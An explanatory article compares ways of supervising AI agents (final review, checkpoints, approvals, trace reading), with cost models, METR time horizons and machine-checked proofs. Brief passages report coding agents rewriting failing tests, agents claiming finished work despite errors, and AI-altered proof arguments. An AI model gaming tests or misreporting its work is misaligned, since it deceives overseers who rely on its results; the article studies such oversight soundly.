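# Supervising AI agents by their results: final review, checkpoints and full traces compared

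## What it means to supervise an agent by its results

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, files or a command line. A person gives the agent a goal, and at some point the agent returns work or a decision to the person, which is called the handoff. Supervising an agent by its results means judging what it returns at the end, such as a document, an answer or a code change, without monitoring the steps. Other arrangements involve the person more closely in the work and take more time and attention. The practical question is which arrangement catches the most errors for the least human effort.

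Four designs are common. In action approval, the agent asks permission for a single action, which the person allows or refuses. A checkpoint is a planned stop between start and finish at which the person checks a plan or a partial result. In trace reading, the person goes through the record of the agent's steps, which may include its stated reasons, tool calls and screenshots. In final review, the person judges only the finished product. A product can combine these designs, and Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for agents that work in a browser, has all four. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Magentic-UI users can edit the plan before the run, must approve irreversible actions, can follow a live view and a text log with screenshots, and get a final answer with a summary of the process.

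### One task, four views

A task from the same group's user study is a good test case. How much would a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets, if they go four times in a year?

Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for a child, children under four go free, and a pass for the whole family costs $250. One visit on day tickets then costs $110, four visits cost $440, and the pass saves $190. Now suppose the agent overlooks the rule about small children and includes $30 per visit for the two-year-old. It calculates $560 for the day tickets and reports a saving of $310.

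Under action approval, the person may see nothing. Magentic-UI requires approval only for irreversible actions, and looking up prices involves none. A stricter version could ask before every action, but the person would then approve opening the ticket page, scrolling down it and opening the membership page, which are all correct steps. The toddler's ticket appears only in the agent's sum, so no approval request would show it. Approval would help if the agent tried to buy the pass, which nobody asked it to do.

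A checkpoint before the run shows a sound plan: find the day prices, find the pass price, multiply by four, subtract. A second checkpoint, after the agent has collected the prices, might show two adults at $40 and two children at $30. The person can see the error there if they know or suspect that toddlers go free. But that checkpoint can't catch a mistake in the multiplication that follows.

The full trace contains what the person needs, including a screenshot of the price list with the line about under-fours and the agent's sum. But the person has to find both and connect them, among page loads, closed pop-ups and searches that led nowhere. The trace is also little help in finding errors caused by information the agent never saw. If the aquarium sold a cheaper pass on a page that the agent never opened, every recorded step could be correct and the answer still wrong.

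In final review, the person sees only "$310". The figure is believable, and nothing about it points to the toddler. This is a silent defect, an error that leaves the work looking finished and passing the visible checks. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system for checking web agents' work after the fact. It gives such errors as the reason for building the system, since an agent can still return a result when its errors are in intermediate steps and don't show in the final response. The reviewer can redo the sum from the aquarium's website, but that is most of the job the family wanted to hand over.

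The importance of the error depends on how the family uses the number. For four visits, the pass is cheaper than day tickets whether the family uses the agent's total or the correct one. For two visits, day tickets total $220, which is less than the price of the pass, but the agent's method gives $280 and recommends the pass. A reviewer who checks only whether the advice is sensible would accept the four-visit answer and be right to buy the pass, but would lose money by reusing the method for two visits.

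### When the person looks, and what is on the screen

The names of the four designs combine two choices that a designer can make separately, the timing of oversight and the material shown to the supervisor. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, sorts their oversight work almost entirely by timing. Its four forms are control in advance through instructions and limits, joint planning before the run, monitoring during it, and review afterwards. For the material shown, the taxonomy of interface design in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) has one entry for explaining the agent's activities and a separate one for user control.

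Reviews that take place after a run can differ greatly in what they show. The family could get only the figure, a paragraph of explanation, links to the pages visited, or the whole log. Zhang and colleagues identify the weakness of each. A written summary may describe a filter that the agent never managed to apply. A link may open the page without the agent's search settings, so the person has to reconstruct them. The full log includes every failed attempt and doesn't mark the steps that mattered. There is no reason to expect these forms of review to catch the same errors.

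A person can also read the same trace at different times, whether live, at a pause or the next morning, and the timing affects whether reading it can still prevent anything. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint that appears after a payment, a sent message or a changed record comes too late for consent to mean much. They also warn that a short summary can hide the point at which the decisive action took place. Moving the checkpoint earlier would fix the first problem but not the second.

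If an experiment has one group approve each action with the agent's reasons on screen and shows another group only a final answer, the groups differ in both when they review the work and what they see. Either difference could explain why one group catches more errors.

Someone or something also has to decide when to pause the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, allows for pauses that the designer specifies in advance, that the agent requests, or that the coordinating software triggers on signs such as unusual behavior or rising cost. In each case the software holds the action, shows the context, records the person's decision and resumes accordingly. An agent may not request a pause when one is needed. In the aquarium example, the agent had no doubt about the two-year-old, so it had no reason to ask.

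### What to measure

The detection rate is the share of real errors or harmful actions that the supervisor both notices and stops. A supervisor who reads the trace in the evening and discovers that the agent bought the wrong pass at noon has noticed the error too late to stop it, so any comparison should record harm done before the check separately. Accepting an agent's work when it is wrong is called overreliance. A comparison should also measure the opposite failure, refusing good work, because a supervisor who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100 percent.

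Human time is the minutes spent checking, including the time to find one's place again after an interruption. Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and similar factors. Checking can take little time and still be a heavy workload. For example, forty permission requests spread over an afternoon may take ten minutes in all but make it hard to get other work done. Confidence is how sure the person feels about the verdict. It is of little use without a measure of accuracy, because an explanation that makes the family surer of the wrong answer, $310, makes matters worse.

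An invented example shows how these measures can favor different designs. An agent does 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong. Reviewers of the final product spend 2 minutes per task, catch 40 percent of the errors and reject 2 percent of the good work. Reviewers who read the full trace spend 12 minutes per task and catch 80 percent of the errors. They also reject 10 percent of the good work, because a long trace contains many steps that look odd but are harmless.

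| Per 100 tasks, 10 of them wrong | Final review | Trace reading |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 4 | 8 |
| Errors accepted | 6 | 2 |
| Good work refused | about 2 | 9 |
| Human time | 200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Time per error caught | 50 minutes | 150 minutes |

Final review takes a third as much time per error caught as reading full traces, but it misses three times as many errors. No design here both catches the most errors and takes the least time. Reading traces takes 1,000 more minutes and catches 4 more errors, or 250 minutes for each additional error. That time is well spent if a missed error means a wrong payment to a supplier, but far too long if it means a family misjudges its savings. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) provides a formal cost model for this kind of trade-off, comparing confirmation at intermediate points with confirmation only at the end.

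Error prevalence, the share of checked items that contain an error, also affects the result. The time per error caught is t / (p × d), where t is the checking time per task, p the prevalence and d the detection rate. If the agent improves until only 2 tasks in 100 are wrong, the time per error caught rises fivefold in both designs, to 250 and 750 minutes. This optimistically assumes that people stay just as alert when errors become rare.

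A reviewer who catches an error also has to get it fixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a person has to find and define the problem before taking control to correct it. A reviewer who senses that $310 is too high knows less about how to fix the error than one who has found the extra child.

### Why reading every step stops being practical

When agents did small jobs, a careful person could read everything they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to track the growth of those jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task in a set, mostly software work, takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this length to an agent's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

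In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on November 20, 2026, and added much longer tasks to the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of the update, reports that frontier models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows roughly tenfold in a year.

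Human reading speed does not grow. If a supervisor can read the record of a job in a tenth of the time an expert would need to do it, a one-hour job takes six minutes to check, and a job that fills a 40-hour week takes four hours. After another year on the same trend, the job would be 400 hours long, and reading its record would take 40 hours. The fixed ratio is a simplification, because METR does not measure the length of traces and agents often take fewer actions than people do. Watching the agent live does not solve the problem. METR stresses that the horizon is not the time an agent spends working; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the steps arrive faster than an expert would have produced them.

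By definition, the agent fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a person who doesn't check the work because the record is longer would accept a lot of bad work. Automatic scoring would help, and METR's standard tasks include it, but plenty of real work does not. Faisal describes a newer METR task in which models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own use. METR's staff had to score the results themselves, and they judged none of them good enough to use.

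The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Horizons may also be much shorter for everyday work than for METR's clean, well-specified tasks. Faisal relays an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal company data, that the horizon for real work at 80 percent success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. If Naam is right, a person can still read many single jobs from start to finish, and the difficulty is having many of them at once.

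### What each kind of evidence can establish

To measure a detection rate, someone has to know which items are wrong independently of the person checking them. Otherwise, the errors the checker misses are never counted. This requirement explains most of the strengths and gaps in the research.

In experiments, researchers can know which outputs are wrong because they plant the errors or verify the answers themselves. In laboratory studies of people supervising automated machines, they can control how often the machine fails and measure the effect on attention, though monitoring a gauge or an alarm is very different from reading a page of fluent text. Code review experiments test people on something agents now produce in quantity, but code has tests and a visible list of changes, which other work, such as a holiday plan, lacks. Experiments with AI agents are the most directly relevant, but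 they tend to be small and short, and participants seldom have their own money or reputation at stake. Planted errors may also be far more common than errors in ordinary use.

Usage logs and code review records cover real work at a larger scale than laboratory studies can. They show how often people approve, interrupt or send back work, but rarely whether an approval was right. A high approval rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that the supervisor has stopped reading. Interviews and surveys can help distinguish the two, since people can explain why they stopped reading, but they cannot measure how often this happens. Incident reports prove that a given failure is possible but are little help in estimating how common it is, because they begin with a failure that somebody noticed.

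Formal models need no participants. This approach derives results from assumed error rates and the resources needed for checking, so its recommendations are only as good as those assumptions.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) recommend judging the quality of evidence for each claim instead of giving each source a fixed grade. They also attribute any reported result to the combination of the model, the software around it, the environment and the person or institution that delegates. An experiment on trace reading with a 2025 model in one interface is therefore mainly evidence about that combination. Its findings about human attention probably carry over to newer agents better than its error counts do.

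## Models of how often a person should check

Formal models of agent supervision build on the theory that factory managers used to decide how often to check work. The simplest result is a rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming set out in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Suppose a factory receives parts, some of them defective. Inspecting a part has a fixed cost, and letting a defective part into production costs more. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none (SPC for Excel, *Inspecting Supplier Material*, 2005).

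Inspecting a part costs a factory a fixed amount. Skipping the inspection costs, on average, the share of defective parts times the cost of one defect. The factory should inspect every part if that share is larger than the inspection cost divided by the defect cost, and none if it is smaller. Inspecting half the parts costs the average of these two options, so it is never cheaper than the better of the two. The same rule applies to an agent's results. If reviewing a result takes 2 minutes and fixing a missed error takes 40, the threshold is 2/40, or 5 percent, and a person should review every result from an agent that is wrong more often than that.

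The rule assumes that the factory has a stable error rate and knows it. An agent's error rate is seldom stable, because developers replace the underlying model, websites change and the next task may be harder than the last. The person learns the error rate by checking a sample of results, a benefit that the rule leaves out.

A second body of theory concerns where to place inspectors along a production line. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) deals with inspectors who make mistakes. It uses dynamic programming, which solves the last stage first and works backward. At each stage, inspection is usually worthwhile in one range of conditions and not in another, although Eppen and Hurst found that this division does not hold in general. Later models also include the effect of inspection stations on the speed of the line.

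An agent's mistake takes more work to fix than a faulty part, because the person has to go back through the agent's steps to find the mistake, and the agent then has to repeat everything that depended on it.

### How people find an agent's error

In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues at Georgia Tech first watched eight people supervise real agents in 45-minute sessions. Each participant did five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Thinking aloud, they checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

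Most participants dealt with errors in the same way. They compared the final screenshot with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the history, then read it from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They told the agent how to fix that step and waited while it redid the work from there. The paper calls this the Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo cycle. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

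Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any moment. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the log and the screen. In one run, the log recorded a click on July 4 while the screenshot showed July 9, which someone reading only the text log would have missed.

Eight people are too few to show how common the cycle is. The instructions also made it more likely, because a person who is allowed to look only at the end can do little except search backward through the record.

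### The formula

The model assigns a time to each part of the cycle and is used to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. A task has N steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability p. In the model, once a step goes wrong, every later state is wrong too. The chance that a run of n steps is all correct is therefore pⁿ. For ten steps at 90 percent each, that is about 35 percent.

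Suppose the person last verified the work after step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + pʲ⁻ⁱ · V(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − p) · [g(m − i) + f + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The first term, c, is the time to confirm the state at j. If everything is right, the person carries on from j, and V(j) is the lowest expected time from there to the end. The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could occur. If step m is the first wrong one, the person inspects m − i steps at g seconds each, spends f seconds explaining the correction and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j at r seconds each. Work then continues from step m − 1, the last good one. Zhou and colleagues let the accuracy and the times vary from step to step, but the version above holds them constant.

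To choose the checkpoints, the algorithm starts at the last step, N, where there is always a check and no time remains. From step N − 1, the next check can only be at N. From step N − 2, it can be at N − 1 or N, and the algorithm keeps the option with the shorter remaining time. It works back to the start in this way, storing the best next check for each step in a table. If an error sends the work back to an earlier step, the software can look up the next check there. It has to run the calculation again only if the agent changes its plan.

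The model for choosing checkpoints leaves out correction time, on the grounds that every error needs fixing no matter when the person finds it. This omission would affect the choice of checkpoints if late corrections took longer to explain than early ones.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose the task has two steps, c, g and r all equal 1, and f is left out. One schedule checks after each step, and the other checks only at the end. Neither schedule changes after an error.

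Suppose a single step has expected time A. Checking it takes 1 unit of time. With probability 1 − p the step is wrong, and the person spends 1 unit on diagnosis and 1 on the redo, then starts again from the check. So A = 1 + (1 − p)(2 + A), which gives A = (3 − 2p)/p. Checking after each of two steps takes twice as long, (6 − 4p)/p.

The expected time with one check at the end is B. The check takes 1 unit of time. If step 1 is wrong, the person inspects one step, the agent redoes two and the process starts over, which takes an expected 3 + B. If step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, the person inspects two steps, the agent redoes one and one step remains to be checked, which takes an expected 3 + A. So B = 1 + (1 − p)(3 + B) + p(1 − p)(3 + A), which gives B = (7 − 5p − p²)/p.

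| Accuracy per step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The two schedules take equal time at an accuracy of about 62 percent. Above that, the final check alone is faster. The intermediate check takes 1 unit of time on every run but saves time only when step 1 is wrong, which happens 1 time in 20 at 95 percent accuracy.

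The crossing point depends on small choices in the formula. For instance, the formula counts diagnosis even when only one step lies between two checks and there is nothing left to locate. Leaving diagnosis out in that case moves the crossing point to 78 percent.

### Accuracy, length and the cost of redoing work

Checking earlier saves more time when steps take longer to redo. In the two-step example, suppose each step has probability p of being correct, and redoing a step takes r times as long as confirming one. Checking only at the end is faster when (1 − p)(1 + r + p) is less than 1. That requires p to be above about 62 percent if redoing a step takes as long as confirming it, and above about 92 percent if redoing takes ten times as long.

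Agents' accuracy has changed a lot since the authors chose their numbers. They cite success rates of 30 to 60 percent on benchmarks such as OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and name GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as examples of current models. For their later test with 48 people, they assumed an accuracy per step of 87.5 percent over 8 steps of shopping, 91 percent over 12 steps of image editing and 93 percent over 16 steps of Overcooked. In each case, the agent has roughly a one in three chance of finishing without an error.

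Those figures describe older systems. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4 percent on OSWorld for Claude Opus 5. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best agents score 98 percent on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The next table applies the formula to a ten-step task, again with all costs set to 1, for a range of success rates that includes both the old and the new ones.

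| Accuracy per step | Whole task right | Check every step | Check at middle and end | Check only at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 22.9 | 27.9 | 39.9 |
| 90% | 35% | 13.3 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 60% | 11.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 98% | 82% | 10.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 99.8% | 98% | 10.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

At the success rates assumed in the paper, a check midway through the task saves about a quarter of the time. At a success rate near Claude Opus 5's OSWorld score, it makes no difference, and at 98 percent it wastes time. Benchmark scores correspond only loosely to these success rates, because benchmark tasks vary in length and a score of 98 percent doesn't mean that 98 percent of tasks were perfect.

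The table assumes a ten-step task, but people give better agents longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.8 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of completing a 100-step task without error, the same chance as an agent at 98 percent on a ten-step task. With a single check at the end of the 100 steps, the total is 20.8 units. Adding a check in the middle reduces it to 12.3, and four evenly spaced checks reduce it to 9.4. Finding an error early matters far more than in a ten-step task, because an error at step 10 of 100 can spoil 90 steps of later work.

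A rough rule, which is not in the paper, covers both effects when errors are rare. Checking every n steps costs c/n per step. Errors occur at a rate of 1 − p per step, and each costs on average about n/2 steps of diagnosis and n/2 steps of redoing. The total is lowest when

n ≈ √(2c / ((1 − p)(g + r))).

With all costs set to 1, the best spacing between checks is about 3 steps at 90 percent accuracy per step, 7 at 98 percent and 22 at 99.8 percent. If tasks become ten times longer and errors per step ten times rarer, the best spacing only about triples, growing with the square root of ten. The person then makes about three times as many checks per task, but about a third as many per hour of delegated work.

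Zhou and colleagues found much the same pattern in their own simulations. For a 16-step image-editing task with 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose and 10 to redo each step, the model schedules a check after almost every step at accuracies up to 70 percent, but only one check, at the end, at 99 percent. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable, the checks clustered around those steps.

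They also compared the optimized schedule with random ones, simulating 5,000 runs of each. Schedules with very few or very many checks took longer, and the optimized schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. Getting the number of checks about right therefore matters more than their exact positions, at least when all steps are equally risky. The simulations used the model's own assumptions, so they show that the algorithm works but not that the assumptions are true.

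The time needed to redo work may also not grow steadily with the number of steps. *RippleCP* (2026) measured how much time coding agents save by restarting from a stored state. The first restart point saved 100 seconds per task. A second one, placed one step later, preserved 41.8 seconds of work but saved no time. A designer who counts every preserved step as time saved will schedule too many stops.

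People may not follow an optimal schedule. In an early laboratory study, Sheridan and Rouse had people predict the output of a randomly disturbed system and choose how far ahead to predict. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were the best choice. People who set their own checking schedule for a reliable agent may likewise check too often.

### Testing the assumptions

The model works only if results can be clearly judged right or wrong. In two hotel-booking trials in the eight-person study, the agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and participants could not say whether that was an error. Even benchmark designers have trouble telling right results from wrong ones. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong, mostly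 because the scoring program had rejected valid work. Anyone who takes p from such scores will set it too low and check too often.

The assumption that errors spread has better support. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. But the study left out runs that succeeded after an agent recovered from a mistake. Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that agents never recover unaided, so it exaggerates the value of early checks for agents that sometimes do.

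Wang and colleagues also tested something similar to the redo step, and found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The person's correction therefore matters a great deal, yet the formula gives the corrected step the same chance of success as before. If a clear instruction usually fixes the problem, the formula overstates the burden of errors, especially for weak agents.

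The examples above also assume that every step is equally risky. In that case, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord (2025) found that this pattern fit METR's data well in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. If so, checks should come nearer the start of a task.

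Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curve can't show whether risk decreases during each task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore be too high an estimate for long ones, in which case a schedule based on it would have too few checks.

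The formula doesn't account for irreversible harm. It measures only time, and redoing the work can't always restore a deleted file or recall an email sent to the wrong person. The paper acknowledges this and suggests mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends matching human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action.

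When a mistake would lose a known amount of money, the calculation can include that amount. Suppose an agent with 99.8 percent accuracy per step takes five steps and then buys a nonrefundable $250 pass. The chance that it has made a mistake before the purchase is about 1 percent, so the expected loss is about $2.50. A reliable check just before the purchase is worth making if the family values the time it takes at less than $2.50, even though the ten-step table has no check at that point.

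My larger doubt would be about whose time the model counts.

The model's redo term counts all the time the agent spends redoing work as time the person spends waiting. A supervisor with other work to do in the meantime might object that they lose much less time than this. If redoing takes none of the person's time, a single check at the end is best in the two-step example at every accuracy. In long tasks, some intermediate checks are still worthwhile because diagnosis takes the person's own time, but they should be farther apart than when the person has to wait.

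### When the person misses errors

The model also assumes that a person who checks wrong work always notices the error. In the eight-person study, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, they saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first bad step, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

The following extension is this reference's own. Let d be the detection rate. After N steps the work contains an error with probability 1 − pᴺ, and the person misses it with probability 1 − d. With one final check, the chance of accepting wrong work is

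(1 − d)(1 − pᴺ).

For a ten-step task, the detection rates of 80 and 40 percent from the invented example in the previous section give these results:

| Whole task right | Wrong work accepted, d = 80% | Wrong work accepted, d = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13% | 39% |
| 82% | 3.7% | 11% |
| 98% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

A better agent reduces the risk in every column, but d may change as agents improve. Artificial Analysis found that top agents now lose points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and that they usually report the work as done anyway. A wrong number in a neat spreadsheet is harder to spot than a missing spreadsheet. If success rises from 82 to 98 percent while detection falls from 80 to 40 percent, errors become nine times rarer, but accepted errors become only three times rarer.

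The formula covers one review of one submission. If the agent starts from scratch after each rejection and the person reviews every new attempt, each attempt is another chance to accept wrong work. When the agent succeeds on 35 percent of attempts and the person detects 80 percent of wrong results, 27 percent of the results the person accepts are wrong.

Missed errors also distort the search for the fastest schedule, because nobody spends time diagnosing them or redoing the work. In the ten-step task at 90 percent accuracy, a person who approves everything at the end spends 1 unit of time, while a person who catches every error spends 12.8. Minimizing time alone would therefore lead to approving everything, so the model also needs a penalty for each accepted error, as in Deming's rule.

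If review catches only a fraction d of errors, the error rate above which Deming's rule favors reviewing everything rises to the inspection cost divided by d times the defect cost. When a review takes 2 minutes and an uncaught error loses 40, the threshold is 5 percent with perfect detection and 12.5 percent with 40 percent detection. Under the rule, a person should therefore review all the work of an agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time in the first case, but in the second should review none of it or find a better way to review.

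Intermediate checks give the person a second chance to notice an early error, but only if the second check differs from the first. Someone who accepted a toddler's ticket at the checkpoint will probably accept it again at the end. Missing an error at a checkpoint also makes it harder to find later in Zhou and colleagues' scheme, which treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct. If the final result looks wrong, the person searches only the steps after the checkpoint, so they don't find the cause.

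*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can check an AI's output over several rounds, where the chance of catching an error in each round depends on the effort spent. These rounds are mathematically equivalent to one check with a combined detection rate and a combined cost. Whether five one-minute checks catch more errors than one five-minute check depends on how quickly a person can get back into the work and how much of it is on the screen, both of which the model takes as given.

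## What a finished result can and cannot show

How much a reviewer can catch depends first on what the finished work contains. Some results contain everything a person needs to judge them, while others look the same whether the agent did the job well or badly.

Checking a result can take far less work than producing it, which is a large advantage of supervising by results. The textbook example is 3-SAT, which can be described as a set of on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a position for each of three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its specified position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that meets every condition. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, but a person can check a proposed setting by going through the list once, without any record of how the agent found it.

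The advantage disappears when the answer is that no setting works, because nobody knows a short way to confirm this that works in every case. Everyday tasks show the same difference. A family can check an agent's report of a cheaper aquarium pass by opening the page, but to check a report that no cheaper pass exists, they have to repeat the search.

Judging results also lets people ask for things they don't know how to make. A shop owner can ask for a website that loads in under a second without knowing what makes websites slow. A supervisor who approves each step tends to limit the agent to methods the supervisor already recognizes.

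### Machine-checked proofs

A person can now accept some mathematical results without following the work. A formal proof spells out an argument in such detail that a program can check every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program most mathematicians use for this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

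Checking the result this way saves human attention more than computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician who writes the blog describes running out of memory trying to check those 13 million lines. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of true-or-false variables. If c were 0.1, the time would double with every ten variables added. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2 raised to a power of order n · (log log n)/√(log n), apart from a much smaller factor. The fraction multiplying n shrinks toward zero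 as n grows, so for any c above zero the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The hypothesis still fails, because the Lean fraction also shrinks toward zero, though later than the paper's. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, when log n is 65,536, log log n is 16, so the paper's fraction is 16/256, or 1/16, and the Lean fraction is 256/256, or 1. When log n is 2³², the Lean fraction is down to 1/64.

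Lean checks whether the theorem in the file follows from the file's definitions and axioms. A person still has to read the statement, definitions and assumptions.

A theorem's statement in Lean can be subtly wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A definition that nothing satisfies is more dangerous, because any theorem about all such objects is trivially true and Lean will accept its proof. The code may also leave out the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that month, and Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 theorems with Lean code. OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

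Definitions take longer to read. For the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions fill about 5,600 lines. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, both Lean proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for an ordinary computer. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that an outside researcher, Carlos Toledo, built checks to close this gap. Toledo still lists the match between Lean's version of the hypothesis and the textbook's as "a reading, not a theorem."

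Software can reduce how much a person has to read to check a proof's assumptions. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, takes a challenge file containing the statement to be proved, a solution file containing the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. A person reads the challenge and the list, and the tool checks that the solution proves the statement using only those axioms. It can also run a second, independently written checker, in case the first has a bug.

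Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries all the settings on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The theorem is true and important, but a company that had asked for a faster 3-SAT program would have received nothing it could use. No checker would have flagged this, because the company had not mentioned inputs of practical size.

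Checking a theorem in Lean also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments don't correspond. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal proof then establishes the formal theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

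DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach, arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the attention this requires. Their objection has force if the purpose is understanding, but someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can do without that understanding.

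### The case for judging the process

Few agent tasks have a checker like Lean. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022 by the nonprofit research lab Ought, is the best-known argument for supervising steps instead of results. It is about training AI systems. Developers of a process-based system break a task into steps that people can understand, then supervise the reasoning in each, while developers of an outcome-based system train the whole system on its final results.

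Ought gives two reasons for supervising the process rather than the outcome. Some tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, have no outcome to train on, or none that arrives in time. Also, a system trained on a measure may find ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

Ought (2022) illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on the returns that followed past trades, product launches and hires, so that it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that a supervisor using AI tools judges good in advance. A mixed design would use a statistical predictor of long-term results to choose among several actions that all look good in advance.

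The second reason applies less directly to a person reviewing an agent's work, because reviewing one result doesn't train the agent. But a reviewer who sends work back until it looks right is also selecting for work that looks right. The measure can also fail within a single task. Coding agents asked to make failing tests pass have sometimes rewritten the tests.

Some evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared two programs for scoring solutions, one trained on whether the final answer was right and the other on human labels for each step. The second was much more reliable, although OpenAI noted that it was unknown whether this would hold outside mathematics. An earlier DeepMind study (Uesato et al., 2022) counted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a check of the answer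 alone would miss. With the best earlier method, 14 percent of the correctly answered problems had such an error. Feedback on the reasoning helped reduce the share to 3.4 percent.

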